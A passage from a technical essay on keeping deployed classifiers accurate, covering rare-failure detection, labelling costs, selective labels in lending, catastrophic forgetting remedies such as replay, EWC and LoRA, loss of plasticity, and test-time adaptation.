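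Opponents who react to the learner are harder to handle. For linear classifiers, *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) bounds the total number of mistakes and abstentions by a quantity on the order of $d^{4.67}\,T^{3/4}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $T$ is the number of inputs. With ten features and a million inputs, this exceeds a billion, so the bound guarantees nothing at that scale. It is still unknown whether a learner can do well against such opponents with every set of rules of limited complexity.

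## Finding and labelling rare failures in deployment

The guarantees in the previous section require someone to supply correct labels, either after each prediction or on request. Most deployed classifiers have no such source of labels. A fleet of cars might film a hundred horse-drawn carts a day, but the recordings are unlabelled, and the classifier may have classified every cart as a car. Step 4 of the argument therefore requires people or software to find these cases among millions of ordinary ones and label them correctly.

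### The base-rate problem

Suppose a classifier processes 1,000,000 inputs and a rare category makes up 1 in 10,000 of them, so there are 100 cases to find. Engineers build a detector that catches 90% of the rare cases and wrongly flags only 1% of everything else. The number of flagged inputs is

$$0.9 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 999{,}900 = 90 + 9{,}999 = 10{,}089$$

Reviewers have to label about 112 inputs for each rare case they find, which is a lot for a detector that seems accurate. Labelling at random would take about 10,000 per case.

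Nearly all of the labelling work comes from false flags, so reducing them saves far more work than catching extra cases. Reviewers would still need 102 labels per rare case found if the detector caught 99% of rare cases, but only 12 if it caught 90% and wrongly flagged just 0.1% of other inputs.

Ten of the 100 cases go undetected. These are probably the ones that look most like ordinary inputs, so the next training set will lack the examples the classifier is most likely to get wrong.

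### Choosing inputs by the classifier's own signals

The simplest rule is to label the inputs on which the classifier has low confidence, meaning that it gives even the top class a low probability. This rule misses confident errors, because confidence reflects how much higher one known class scores than the others, not whether the input belongs to any of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained only to tell cars from trucks, which may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars.

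They tested 14 networks on ImageNet and on pictures from outside its categories, setting the confidence cutoff so that 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures passed as familiar. On average, over 60% of the unfamiliar pictures passed too. In the example above, a detector with these error rates would find fewer than 40 of the 100 rare cases and raise about 50,000 false flags, so reviewers would have to label more than 1,250 pictures for each rare case they found. Low confidence also flags many ambiguous pictures that aren't new, such as photographs of several known objects.

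Another approach is to measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D_i(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu_i)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_i)}$$

where $z$ is the list of features, $\mu_i$ is the average for class $i$, and $\Sigma$ records how much the features normally vary. If one feature typically varies by 10 and another by 1, a difference of 10 in the first gives a distance of 1, while the same difference in the second gives a distance of 10.

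Distance-based detection can catch a confident error, but only if the network's features distinguish the new input from the old ones. Li and colleagues trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar picture only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, because the network's training had never required features that separate dogs from cats. In tests with ImageNet networks, using only the most informative combinations of features improved detection by over 10 percentage points on average. But finding those combinations required examples of the unfamiliar inputs, and the best combinations for one kind of input made detection worse for others.

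Engineers can also train several models and label the inputs on which they disagree. This finds cases that at least one model gets right, but misses errors the models share, which Kim and colleagues found to be common among language models. Li and colleagues add that models agree more closely as their training data grow, even though unfamiliar inputs are no less common.

A classifier can also have an extra class for "anything else", trained on examples of other things. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the extra class contained cups and skyscrapers. The classifier correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but could not reliably do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. This approach works if engineers can guess roughly what the new inputs will look like.

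### User reports and random audits

User reports can reveal confident errors because they don't depend on the classifier's own signals. *Positive-First Most Ambiguous* (Zaher, Buisson and Joly, 2026) mentions Pl@ntNet, which uses feedback from its users to improve its plant recognition models. But people report only errors they can see, recognise and care about. A user notices spam in the inbox but may never learn that the filter blocked a genuine message, and somebody who needs an app to name a rare plant may not know when the name is wrong.

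In a random audit, reviewers label randomly chosen inputs, regardless of how the classifier or its users judged them. This doesn't systematically miss any kind of error, but it finds rare errors very slowly. An audit of 1,000 inputs has less than a 10% chance of including even one example of a category that makes up 1 in 10,000 inputs. Random audits are better suited to estimating the overall error rate.

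Engineers can make audits more efficient with importance sampling. They label a larger share of the likely rare cases than of other inputs, then weight each label to correct for the difference. If reviewers check a tenth of the flagged inputs, each checked input counts as ten. *Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) used a version of this to estimate a classifier's F-score, which combines precision (the share of its flags that are right) and recall (the share of rare cases it catches). With as few as 100 labels, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.07, and the method needed as little as a tenth of the labels that competing methods did.

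Even so, the ten unseen cases in the earlier example are among 989,911 unflagged inputs, so reviewers would have to label about 99,000 of those inputs, on average, to find one. If a smaller sample contains none, the detector may appear to catch every failure.

### Searching for more of a known category

Finding rare failures becomes easier once engineers have a few examples, because they can search for similar cases rather than for anything unusual. Pretrained features can help with this search.

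Mullapudi, Poms and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Rare Category Classifiers on a Tight Labeling Budget*, start from five pictures of a rare category and a large unlabelled pool in which more than 99% of pictures show something else. Their method works as follows:

1. A pretrained network computes features for every picture, and the system ranks the pool by similarity to the average of the five examples.
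2. A person labels the 10 or 20 highest-ranked pictures.
3. The system labels some pictures from the bottom half of the ranking as negatives by itself.
4. A linear classifier trains on all these labels and ranks the pool again. While the person has found fewer positives than negatives, the next pictures to label are the likeliest positives. After that, they are the borderline cases.
5. After every five rounds of labelling, the whole network trains on the labels collected so far, and its improved features replace the old ones.

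Mullapudi and colleagues tested this on 50 species from iNaturalist, each making up about 0.01% to 0.26% of the pictures. With 500 labels per species, the method was about as accurate as a network trained on labels for the full dataset, and more accurate than an earlier method that kept the pretrained features fixed. On 20 kinds of scene, it was still much less accurate than the fully labelled network, even with 1,000 labels per category. The researchers picked only species with more than 50 training pictures, to ensure there were examples to find, and many species in the wild would not meet that condition.

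Letting the software label positives as well made the results worse. Even when it accepted only predictions with at least 98% confidence, a substantial share of its positives were wrong, and training on them distorted the learned category. Automatic negatives are much safer because almost everything in the pool is negative, but the method still needs a person to label the rare positives.

The imbalance makes training harder too. The retraining step uses *Background Splitting* (2021), an earlier method by Mullapudi and colleagues, which also trains the network to reproduce the labels that the pretrained model gives each picture. This stops the network from treating everything outside the rare category as if it were all alike. When 99.98% of the data was background, the method raised mean average precision from 10.6 to 52.9 out of 100.

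### How pretrained features make the search cheaper

In *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020) trained a network on half of ImageNet's classes and used its features to search for the other half. Each search began with five examples of a class that made up about 1 in 500 of the 640,000 pictures. Labelling the pictures most likely to belong to the class found 74% of it with 2,000 labels. This took roughly two labels for each picture found, compared with 500 for random labelling.

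They also reduced the computation by scoring only the nearest neighbours of labelled pictures in each round, instead of the whole pool. On ImageNet, the results were nearly identical, although the system considered less than 7% of the pool.

In a larger trial, hired annotators labelled pictures from an internet company's collection of 10 billion. Each round of selection took seconds on one machine, while searching the whole collection took several minutes on a cluster with tens of thousands of processor cores. The search found about a hundred times as many positives as random sampling. This trial is closer to practice than most experiments on rare categories, although its target categories, such as sushi and bowling, are familiar ones.

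Choosing only the likeliest positives has a drawback, since it tends to return near-duplicates. Zaher and colleagues measured this by dividing each category's pictures into up to 32 visual groups and counting how many groups the search reached. Their method picks pictures that the classifier thinks are positive, but only just. Starting from one positive and five negative examples, it chose 10 pictures a round for 25 rounds, with the datasets' own labels standing in for a user. The table shows the average share of groups reached, using features from DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without labels:

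| Pictures chosen for labelling | Everyday objects (CIFAR-100-LT) | Everyday objects (ImageNet-LT) | Plants (PlantNet300K) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likeliest positives | 87.7% | 77.6% | 62.8% |
| Most uncertain | 89.9% | 80.4% | 67.8% |
| Barely positive | 95.4% | 84.4% | 68.4% |

Random selection reached only 11.1% of the groups on CIFAR-100-LT.

### Where the features fail to separate the category

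In these tests, the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of method. With CLIP's features, the share on plants fell to 59.6%. Zaher and colleagues suspect that telling plant species apart requires more specialised features than general pretraining provides.

Coleman and colleagues found a related problem with categories whose members look different from each other. Their search worked well for "monster truck" and "blackberry", whose pictures lie close together in the feature space, but much less well for "electric blue" and "meal", whose pictures are scattered. A similarity search that starts from five photographs of soup won't find a sandwich. Many deployment failures are also scattered like this. For example, "pedestrians the car failed to recognise" may include people in costumes, behind bushes or pushing bicycles.

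Weak pretraining limits how much deployment data can help. If a network barely distinguishes a rare snake from a common one, it will tend to misclassify the rare snake and also fail to find more pictures of it. The categories that most need new labels are then the hardest to search for. Retraining the features during the search, as Mullapudi and colleagues do, can help, but it requires enough examples found early to learn from.

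A failed search may also mean that the category is very rare. Hartford, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplar Guided Active Learning*, use language-model features to search for rare meanings of words, and stop looking for a meaning once they can show with high probability that it occurs less often than a chosen threshold. With random sampling alone, reviewers would have to label about 30,000 inputs without finding a case to be 95% confident that a category makes up fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs.

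### Learning newly detected classes

Few systems both detect new classes and learn them while in use. Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning After Model Deployment*, built one on a frozen DINOv2 network. It stores an average feature list for each class and uses a form of Mahalanobis distance to decide whether an input belongs to a known class. If not, it asks for a label and updates that class's average:

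$$\mu_i \leftarrow \frac{n_i \mu_i + z}{n_i + 1}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of examples of class $i$ so far. Suppose a feature has averaged 4 over nine pictures of carts, and a tenth picture has a value of 6. The average becomes (9 × 4 + 6)/10 = 4.2. A new class counts as learned after 30 such updates. Until then, the system keeps asking about inputs that resemble it.

In the tests, the classifier started with half of a dataset's classes, then received a random stream with 50 pictures from each old and new class. On CIFAR-100, its final accuracy over all classes was 85.3%, compared with 85.7% for the same kind of classifier trained on all the classes together and 89.7% for full fine-tuning. A few labels per class were therefore enough to nearly match the classifier trained on everything at once. Because the network stays frozen, the updates also avoid the forgetting that often follows retraining.

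These results depended heavily on the features. DINOv2's pretraining used no class labels, but it covered a vast range of images and probably included many of the "new" kinds of object. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 62.6% with a smaller network pretrained without the ImageNet classes that resembled the test classes. The smaller network also differs from DINOv2 in other ways, so unfamiliarity with the classes may not explain the whole gap in accuracy.

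New classes also made up half of the stream, far more than they would in most deployments. The F-score for detecting new inputs was about 80% on CIFAR-100, with the cutoff chosen to make precision and recall similar. That suggests the system wrongly flagged more than 10% of familiar pictures. At that rate, finding each case of a category that makes up 1 in 10,000 inputs would take over 1,200 labels. A stricter cutoff would reduce the false flags but miss more of the new category.

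Kaymak and colleagues assume that human co-workers or other knowledgeable agents supply the labels. Their experiments used the dataset's own labels instead, so every answer was immediate and matched the labels used for scoring. The researchers mention that a model trained on images and text could help, but that its labels might be wrong.

The system also learns nothing from a flagged input if the reviewer assigns it to one of the original classes. It could add a class for horse-drawn carts, but it would not change if it flagged a person walking a bicycle and the reviewer answered "pedestrian". It therefore does not improve on rare cases within common classes, such as the one in the Tempe crash.

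### Feedback that arrives late or on one side only

Some systems get labels automatically, but only for certain decisions. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a spam filter's users can correct mistakes only in the messages they see. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls this the selective labels problem and warns that testing a model only on the labelled cases can be highly misleading. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, hiring, content moderation and wildlife conservation.

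Suppose a new clinic sends 100 messages with test results and a spam filter blocks 95 of them. Users can confirm that a message is legitimate only for the five that arrive. If engineers leave blocked messages out of the next training set, it will contain five of the clinic's messages instead of 100. If they label blocked messages as spam, it will contain all 100, but 95 will be labelled wrongly, and the next filter will probably block all of the clinic's messages.

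Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, measured the effect using data on small loans in Spain from Monedo, an online lender. The company had accepted 39,579 applicants in the usual way and rejected 18,047. It had also approved 1,967 at random, including people it would normally have turned down. Of the loans accepted in the usual way, 39% went bad, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

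A model trained and tested on accepted applicants can therefore look much better than it is. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, such a test predicted that 1.4% of the applicants the model approved would default. When the model was applied to new applicants representative of everyone who applies, 21% of those it approved defaulted.

Giving more weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones helps only if such applicants exist. It can also fail if the original decisions relied on information missing from the data. For instance, a loan officer may have turned people down because of court judgments that aren't in the data. The accepted applicants are then safer than rejected applicants with the same recorded features, and reweighting applicants by those features won't reveal the difference.

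Kozodoi and colleagues improved model evaluation more than they improved training. Their evaluation method uses existing credit scores to estimate each rejected applicant's chance of default, repeatedly draws possible outcomes at random, and averages the model's performance over accepted and rejected applicants together. On the Monedo data, this cut the typical error in estimating the model's AUC from 0.123 to 0.011. In the simulation, adding guessed labels for some rejected applicants to the training data recovered about a quarter of the performance lost to the missing labels.

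Labels can also arrive late. In Monedo's data, a loan counts as bad only after at least three consecutive months of delinquency, so no loan from the past three months can be labelled bad yet. If engineers treat these loans as good, the model learns that the newest customers are the safest. If they wait for the labels, they can't see a change in the applicants until at least three months after it begins.

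Approving loans at random gives an unbiased sample, but it costs money. About 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 random loans went bad, compared with about 770 if they had gone bad at the usual rate of 39%. A spam filter's developers can get a similar sample more cheaply by having reviewers read some of the blocked messages, if users consent. When getting the true label requires a risky action, such as making a loan or performing an invasive medical test, engineers have to decide how many extra bad outcomes the labels are worth.

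## Updating a deployed model without damaging it

Once reviewers have labelled some of the classifier's failures, engineers have to update the model to correct them. Continuing to train on the new examples alone takes the least computation, but it often makes the classifier worse at what it already did well. Step 5 of the argument therefore depends on methods that limit this damage, and on whether those methods also protect rare categories.

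### How new training overwrites old abilities

A neural network uses most of its weights for all the categories it recognises. When it trains on new data, gradient descent adjusts each weight to lower the loss on those data. If the loss includes no old examples, it does not penalise changes that make the network worse at classifying them. For example, a weight that helps the network recognise the wooden wheels of a cart might also affect the score for snow-covered cars. Training on pictures of snowy cars may change that weight and make the network worse at recognising carts.

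Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trained a network on a series of tasks that used the same handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order for each task. When training moved to the second task, the network's performance on the first fell, and it fell further with more training and more tasks. Mixing examples from all the tasks during training prevents this, because the loss rises whenever a change harms performance on the old examples.

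Rare categories are at particular risk because they seldom appear in the new data. If carts make up 1 in 10,000 images and the network trains on batches of 100, about 99 batches in 100 contain no cart. Even a set of 10,000 new images has a 37% chance of containing none. Cars appear in nearly every batch, so training soon corrects any change that makes the network worse at recognising them.

Researchers measure forgetting by comparing a model's current performance on a task with its best earlier performance. *DRAP* (2026), a study of robots that learn one set of tasks after another, uses a measure equivalent to

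$$\text{forgetting}_j(k) = \max_{m<k}\, a_j(m) - a_j(k)$$

where $a_j(k)$ is the success rate on task set $j$ after training stage $k$, and $m$ runs over the earlier stages since the robots first trained on that set. With ordinary fine-tuning, the robots learned each new set, but their success on earlier sets quickly fell towards zero.

Engineers need to calculate the same quantity for each category of a classifier, because overall accuracy can rise even when the classifier stops recognizing a rare category. Suppose an update lowers accuracy on carts from 90% to zero and raises accuracy on everything else from 95% to 95.1%. Overall accuracy still rises by about 0.09 percentage points.

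### Retraining on all the data

To avoid forgetting, developers usually discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the most common strategy for adding substantial new data. It can be expensive, since retraining a large language model may cost millions of dollars in computation. The developer must also have kept the old data.

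Some production systems retrain only on recent data. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a model that predicts how fast machine-learning jobs will run on different hardware. It retrains every night on the last 30 days of records, about 750,000 job attempts, with the most recent day held out for testing. Each retraining produces a separate version, and a pointer selects the one in use, so replacing a model requires no change to the code.

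A 30-day window would be risky for a classifier with rare categories. With the same amount of data, a category that makes up 1 in 10,000 records would have about 75 examples in the window and two or three on the test day. A road classifier retrained this way would have no snow in its training data by summer. Engineers can avoid this by keeping all rare examples, such as labelled carts, in the training data regardless of age.

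Retraining too often can also waste effort. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) tests a rule that can retrain the model, alert engineers, or return to an earlier model. Over 30 runs on one data stream, this rule retrained 60 times before the first change the researchers introduced, compared with 510 times for a simpler binary rule. Some of those early retrainings may have been justified, because the original data were already drifting. Getting labels sooner improved the three-way rule's results on some streams but made them worse on another.

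### Replaying stored examples

Replay is a cheaper approximation to full retraining. It works as follows:

1. After the original training, engineers store a sample of the labelled examples.
2. At each update, they mix stored examples into every batch of new ones, perhaps half and half.
3. They then add some of the new examples to the store, and remove others if it is full.

Replay trains on stored examples of the old categories, so the loss includes errors on those categories again. If the store held all the old data, replay would amount to retraining on everything, except that it starts from the current weights.

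*Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter language model trained in stages to translate requests into settings for managing computing resources. Without protection, the model forgot so much that copying the label of the most similar training example worked better. Its errors on earlier kinds of request looked minor, such as a missing clause or an invented setting, and the researchers saw how serious they were only when they ran the resulting instructions. With replay, the model's average score stayed within 0.05 of the score of a model trained on all the stages together. The experiments used one model and only two orderings of the stages.

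Replay protects an ability only while the buffer contains enough examples of it. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained several algorithms on four parking tasks in a row, with 500,000 steps on each. Two lost the first skill soon after moving to the second task. A third, which kept learning from a buffer of past experience, retained old skills as long as enough samples from those tasks remained in the buffer, and started to lose the first skill only around step 1.25 million.

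How engineers choose the stored examples therefore matters a lot for rare categories. Suppose the original data contain a million images, 100 of them carts. A random 1% sample holds one cart on average and has a 37% chance of holding none. A store with 20 images of each of 1,000 categories would be twice as large but contain 20 carts. It would probably still miss rare cases within common categories. Twenty random pictures labelled "pedestrian" are unlikely to include someone walking a bicycle in the dark, so engineers would have to tag such pictures and store them deliberately.

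### Reconstructing old data in a factory

Companies can't always keep their old data. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of manufacturing, where data volume, governance rules or the systems themselves can prevent storage. The paper's method, ReCL, reconstructs old training data from the network's weights.

Gradient descent tends to push a network towards weights that maximise the margin, roughly the distance between the training examples and the boundary between classes. The examples nearest the boundary largely determine those weights. One can therefore search for inputs that would account for the network's weights, and mix these inputs with the new data as if they were stored training examples.

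Janetzky and colleagues tested ReCL on three public image datasets and a public industrial dataset. They then applied it at Bosch to predictive maintenance, using data from a high-volume precision-machining process, and to streaming data from the company's machines. They report large performance gains in all of these experiments.

The Bosch tests are valuable because they use data from a working factory, but better overall performance on earlier tasks does not show that the model still recognises rare failures. A maintenance model could remain accurate on an old product while forgetting a fault that occurred only twice. ReCL might help with such faults, since unusual examples often lie near the decision boundary and leave more trace in the weights, but it can't recover a fault that the old network never learned to recognise.

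The order of updates can also affect a model's performance. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for models that find defects in a changing series of industrial products, found that performance depended on both the detector and the structure of the task stream.

### Penalising changes to important weights

Kirkpatrick and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need the old examples during an update. A large network usually has many sets of weights that perform equally well, so there is probably a good solution for the new task close to the old one. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) searches for it in three steps:

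1. When training on the old task ends, record the value of every weight, $\theta^*_{A,i}$.
2. Estimate each weight's importance, $F_i$, which is roughly how sharply the old task's loss rises when that weight changes.
3. Train on the new task with a penalty for moving the important weights.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2$$

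where $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the loss on the new task and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. The penalty acts like a set of springs that pull the weights back to their old values, with stiffer springs on the important ones.

Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1, with importances of 10 and 0.1. The new task needs them to add up to 4, and its loss is half the square of the difference from 4. Plain training raises both weights to 2. With $\lambda = 1$, EWC leaves the important weight almost alone and moves the other:

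| Method | Final weights | Loss on new task | Rise in loss on old task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | 2.00, 2.00 | 0 | 5.05 |
| Same penalty on both weights | 1.28, 1.28 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| EWC | 1.02, 2.80 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

In the middle row, both weights have the average importance, 5.05. This does worse than EWC on both tasks because it restricts the unimportant weight and doesn't protect the important one enough. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern with the shuffled digits. An equal penalty on every weight reduced forgetting but prevented the network from learning the new task properly, while EWC reduced forgetting and still let the network learn the new task well.

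They also trained a game-playing network on sets of ten Atari games, with scores scaled so that reaching human level on every game gave a total of 10. With plain training, the total stayed below 1 because the network never learned more than one game at a time, but with EWC it learned several. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, a replication using shuffled and rotated digits, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows the learning of new tasks.

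EWC is weaker than full retraining for rare categories because $F_i$ is an average over the old data. Suppose one weight matters only for carts and another matters just as much, but for every image. If carts make up 1 in 10,000 images, the first weight's importance is 10,000 times smaller than the second's. Raising $\lambda$ enough to protect the first weight would nearly freeze the rest of the network. It is better to calculate the importances on a set with equal numbers of examples from each category, although with only two carts in the set the estimates would be poor. In the Atari experiments, Kirkpatrick and colleagues applied the penalty only to games the network had already played for at least 20 million frames.

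### Freezing the pretrained model

Engineers can also leave the pretrained weights unchanged and train a small addition. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common method for large models. If $W$ is one of the network's weight matrices, the updated network uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $W$ stays fixed and $B$ and $A$ are much smaller matrices that learn from the new data. For a $W$ with 4,096 rows and columns and a $B$ with 8 columns, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536 weights, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in $W$. If the update turns out badly, removing $BA$ restores the old model exactly.

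But training only a small part of a model can still cause forgetting. The language model that managed computing resources forgot its earlier stages even though only an adapter was being trained. Using a separate adapter for each task would prevent overwriting, but the system would then have to choose the right one for each input. For example, a road classifier would have to recognise snow before it could use its "snow" adapter.

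The per-class feature averages that Kaymak and colleagues used avoid this, since a new picture of a cart changes only the cart's average. But the classifier still compares the classes, so after the cart's average changes, it may label as carts some unusual cars that it used to get right.

*LARC* (2026), which predicts the outcomes of automated software-testing jobs, points to another difficulty with small online updates. Each label arrives when a job finishes, and the jobs that have just finished can differ from those now starting. If failing jobs tend to stop early, for example, the first labels to arrive will overstate how often jobs fail, and an update based on them will make the model overestimate the chance that the next jobs will fail.

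Freezing the model takes less computation than full retraining and limits the damage an update can do, but it also limits what the model can learn. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the publication Transformer, compares LoRA to adding sticky notes to a cookbook, which works for small corrections but would not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Full fine-tuning can learn features that the pretrained model lacks, but it can also reduce accuracy on the classes with the fewest examples.

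### Whether pretrained models forget less

Pretraining makes it practical to freeze most of a network, which is probably its clearest benefit for later updates. It is much less certain that a pretrained network also forgets less when engineers change all its weights. Transformer describes catastrophic forgetting as just as inevitable in today's large language models as in early toy networks, and mentions some evidence that larger models may forget more. Hwang and colleagues found that fine-tuning hurt the robustness of CLIP models with the most pretraining data, which also suggests caution.

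*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that fine-tuning a language model causes far less forgetting than people think when engineers choose the training settings to preserve old abilities as well as to learn the new task. If so, poor settings caused some of the forgetting that earlier studies reported.

The study also looked for a warning sign that engineers could use without testing the old abilities. It tracked how far the weights had moved and how the loss on the new task changed, but neither clearly separated the settings that caused catastrophic forgetting from those that didn't. Training for less time would not have prevented forgetting, since it began early. Engineers therefore have to test the old abilities directly, but the study notes that some of these may have no test set. Rare categories are likely to be among them.

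Even a small test set for each known rare category would help. If a classifier gets 90% of carts right, its measured accuracy on 30 of them has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so a fall of 30 points would stand out but a fall of 5 would not. Engineers should keep these pictures out of training, even though they have few to spare.

*HardwareDx* (2026) describes a model that diagnoses faults in data-centre computing hardware. Its developers pretrained it on records from Nvidia's H100 chips and then fine-tuned it for the next generation, the H200. The model reached production-grade performance with a tenth of the H200 data needed to train a model from scratch, and performed about as well as, or slightly better than, models built for a single platform. This result is encouraging for updates to closely related equipment, but it doesn't show whether the model retained its ability to diagnose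 the rarest faults.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Repeated updates can also make a network gradually worse at learning anything new, a problem Dohare and colleagues call loss of plasticity. It can occur even if the network is never tested on old tasks or still has all the old data.

Researchers used pairs of ImageNet classes to test whether networks keep learning well over a long sequence of tasks. A network learned to tell one class from another, such as cats from houses, and was tested on new pictures of them. It then trained on another pair, starting from the same weights. The 1,000 classes allow about half a million pairs, and the tasks did not get harder on average, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well. Early in the sequence, well-tuned networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear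 classifier, or worse. This happened with many architectures, optimisers and learning rates.

In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues added CIFAR-100 classes to a network's training data five at a time, and compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The incrementally trained network did better at first, but fell behind after about 40 classes, and its accuracy was 5% lower with all 100. Forgetting can't explain this, because the old examples were still in the training data.

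Changes in the networks' internal units partly explain the loss of plasticity. As training went on, many units became almost permanently inactive and the rest became less varied, so the networks had less to use for new learning. The popular training techniques Adam, dropout and normalisation made the problem worse. Penalising large weights helped in many cases. The best remedy was continual backpropagation, which gives a tiny share of little-used units new random weights at each step. On CIFAR-100, it eliminated the loss of plasticity.

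How much this problem matters for a deployed classifier depends on how engineers update it. A classifier updated every night for five years would have about 1,800 updates, close to the number of tasks in the ImageNet experiment, though the updates would be much more alike than tasks such as telling cats from houses and telling stop signs from school buses. Retraining from scratch avoids the problem, and so does attaching a new adapter to the same frozen model each time. Dohare and colleagues could not test large language models systematically because of the cost of training them.

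Later work has looked for the cause. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites several proposed explanations, including dormant units and changes in the curvature of the loss (how sharply it bends as the weights change). Identifying the cause might let engineers detect the problem before accuracy falls.

### Adapting without labels

All of these methods need labels. Test-time adaptation tries to adapt the classifier without them by using its own predictions. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), the best-known method, adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident, because confident predictions are right more often on average.

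Tent measures uncertainty by entropy,

$$H(\hat{y}) = -\sum_c p(\hat{y}_c) \log p(\hat{y}_c)$$

where $p(\hat{y}_c)$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69, a 90–10 prediction 0.33, and a completely certain one zero.

For each batch of inputs, Tent first sets the averages and spreads in the network's normalisation layers to those of the current batch, replacing the values learned in training. If snow makes every picture brighter, this removes much of the difference. Tent then adjusts the scales and shifts in those layers, which make up less than 1% of the network's weights, in the direction that lowers the average entropy. The new scales and shifts take effect from the next batch.

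Wang and colleagues tested Tent on images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur. On small photographs with the severest damage, the error rates in per cent were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 40.8 | 67.2 |
| New averages and spreads only | 17.3 | 42.6 |
| Tent | 14.3 | 37.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the new averages and spreads, which don't involve entropy. They alone brought the error on corrupted ImageNet images down to 49.9%, and Tent lowered it further to 44.0%.

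Low entropy doesn't guarantee correct predictions. A classifier that predicts "car" with complete certainty for every input has zero entropy, the same as one that is certain and always right. Wang and colleagues point out that the entropy of a single prediction can be minimized trivially by giving all the probability to the leading class. Tent makes this solution harder to reach by adjusting shared weights for a whole batch, but those weights can still push every input towards one class.

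Adapting a model can increase its error. Wang and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers, and it misclassified 71.3% of them. Tent, which adapts a model by making its predictions more confident, raised the error to 79.8%. When most predictions are wrong, making them more confident tends to reinforce the mistakes. A network trained on house numbers and tested on handwritten digits had an initial error of only 18.2%, and Tent reduced it to 10.0% after one pass through the test images.

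Wang and colleagues shuffled their test images, so a typical batch contained a mix of classes, but a motorway camera may record almost nothing but cars for an hour. If a feature averages 5 for cars and 1 for everything else, its average in a mixed batch is about 3, so cars fall above the average and other things below. In a batch of only cars, the average is 5 and about half the cars fall below it, so the later layers may treat them as something else. Lowering the entropy can then make the model more confident in these errors, and the altered weights carry over to the next batch.

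Entropy minimisation can also reinforce mistakes on rare categories. If the classifier gives a cart a 60% chance of being a car and a 40% chance of being a cart, lowering the entropy of that prediction pushes it towards "car", and without a label there is nothing to correct the mistake.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes EATA, which updates the network only on low-entropy inputs; SAR, which looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the entropy; and AUTO, which raises entropy on unknown inputs instead of lowering it. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) reports that errors can accumulate during adaptation, and cites EATA's finding that adapting to high-entropy inputs can hurt performance. Filtering out uncertain inputs should reduce the damage, but it also removes many of the rare cases the classifier most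 needs to learn.

An engineer who uses Tent should keep the original weights and restore them regularly, so that errors can't accumulate indefinitely. It also makes sense to compare the adapted model with the original on a small labelled sample, particularly one in which some classes are missing or very common. Recalculating only the averages and spreads is a more cautious alternative, but it can also fail on a batch that contains only cars.

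### Weight updates or longer context

Large models can also adapt in deployment through in-context learning, which puts new information in the model's context (the text and images it can refer to as it answers) rather than its weights. A system that has misclassified a cart could store the picture with the correct label and show it to the model when something similar appears. This can't cause catastrophic forgetting, and engineers can delete a bad example at any time.

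Researchers disagree about whether learning from context will be enough. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, sets out the case for context before arguing against it. According to that case, people often need six months in a job before they become useful, but if six months of experience could fit into a model's context, the model would not need to store it in its weights. Training may require vast amounts of data, but developers only have to do it once, and how quickly the model learns within a session matters more to users. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, thinks that continuing to scale up current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning.

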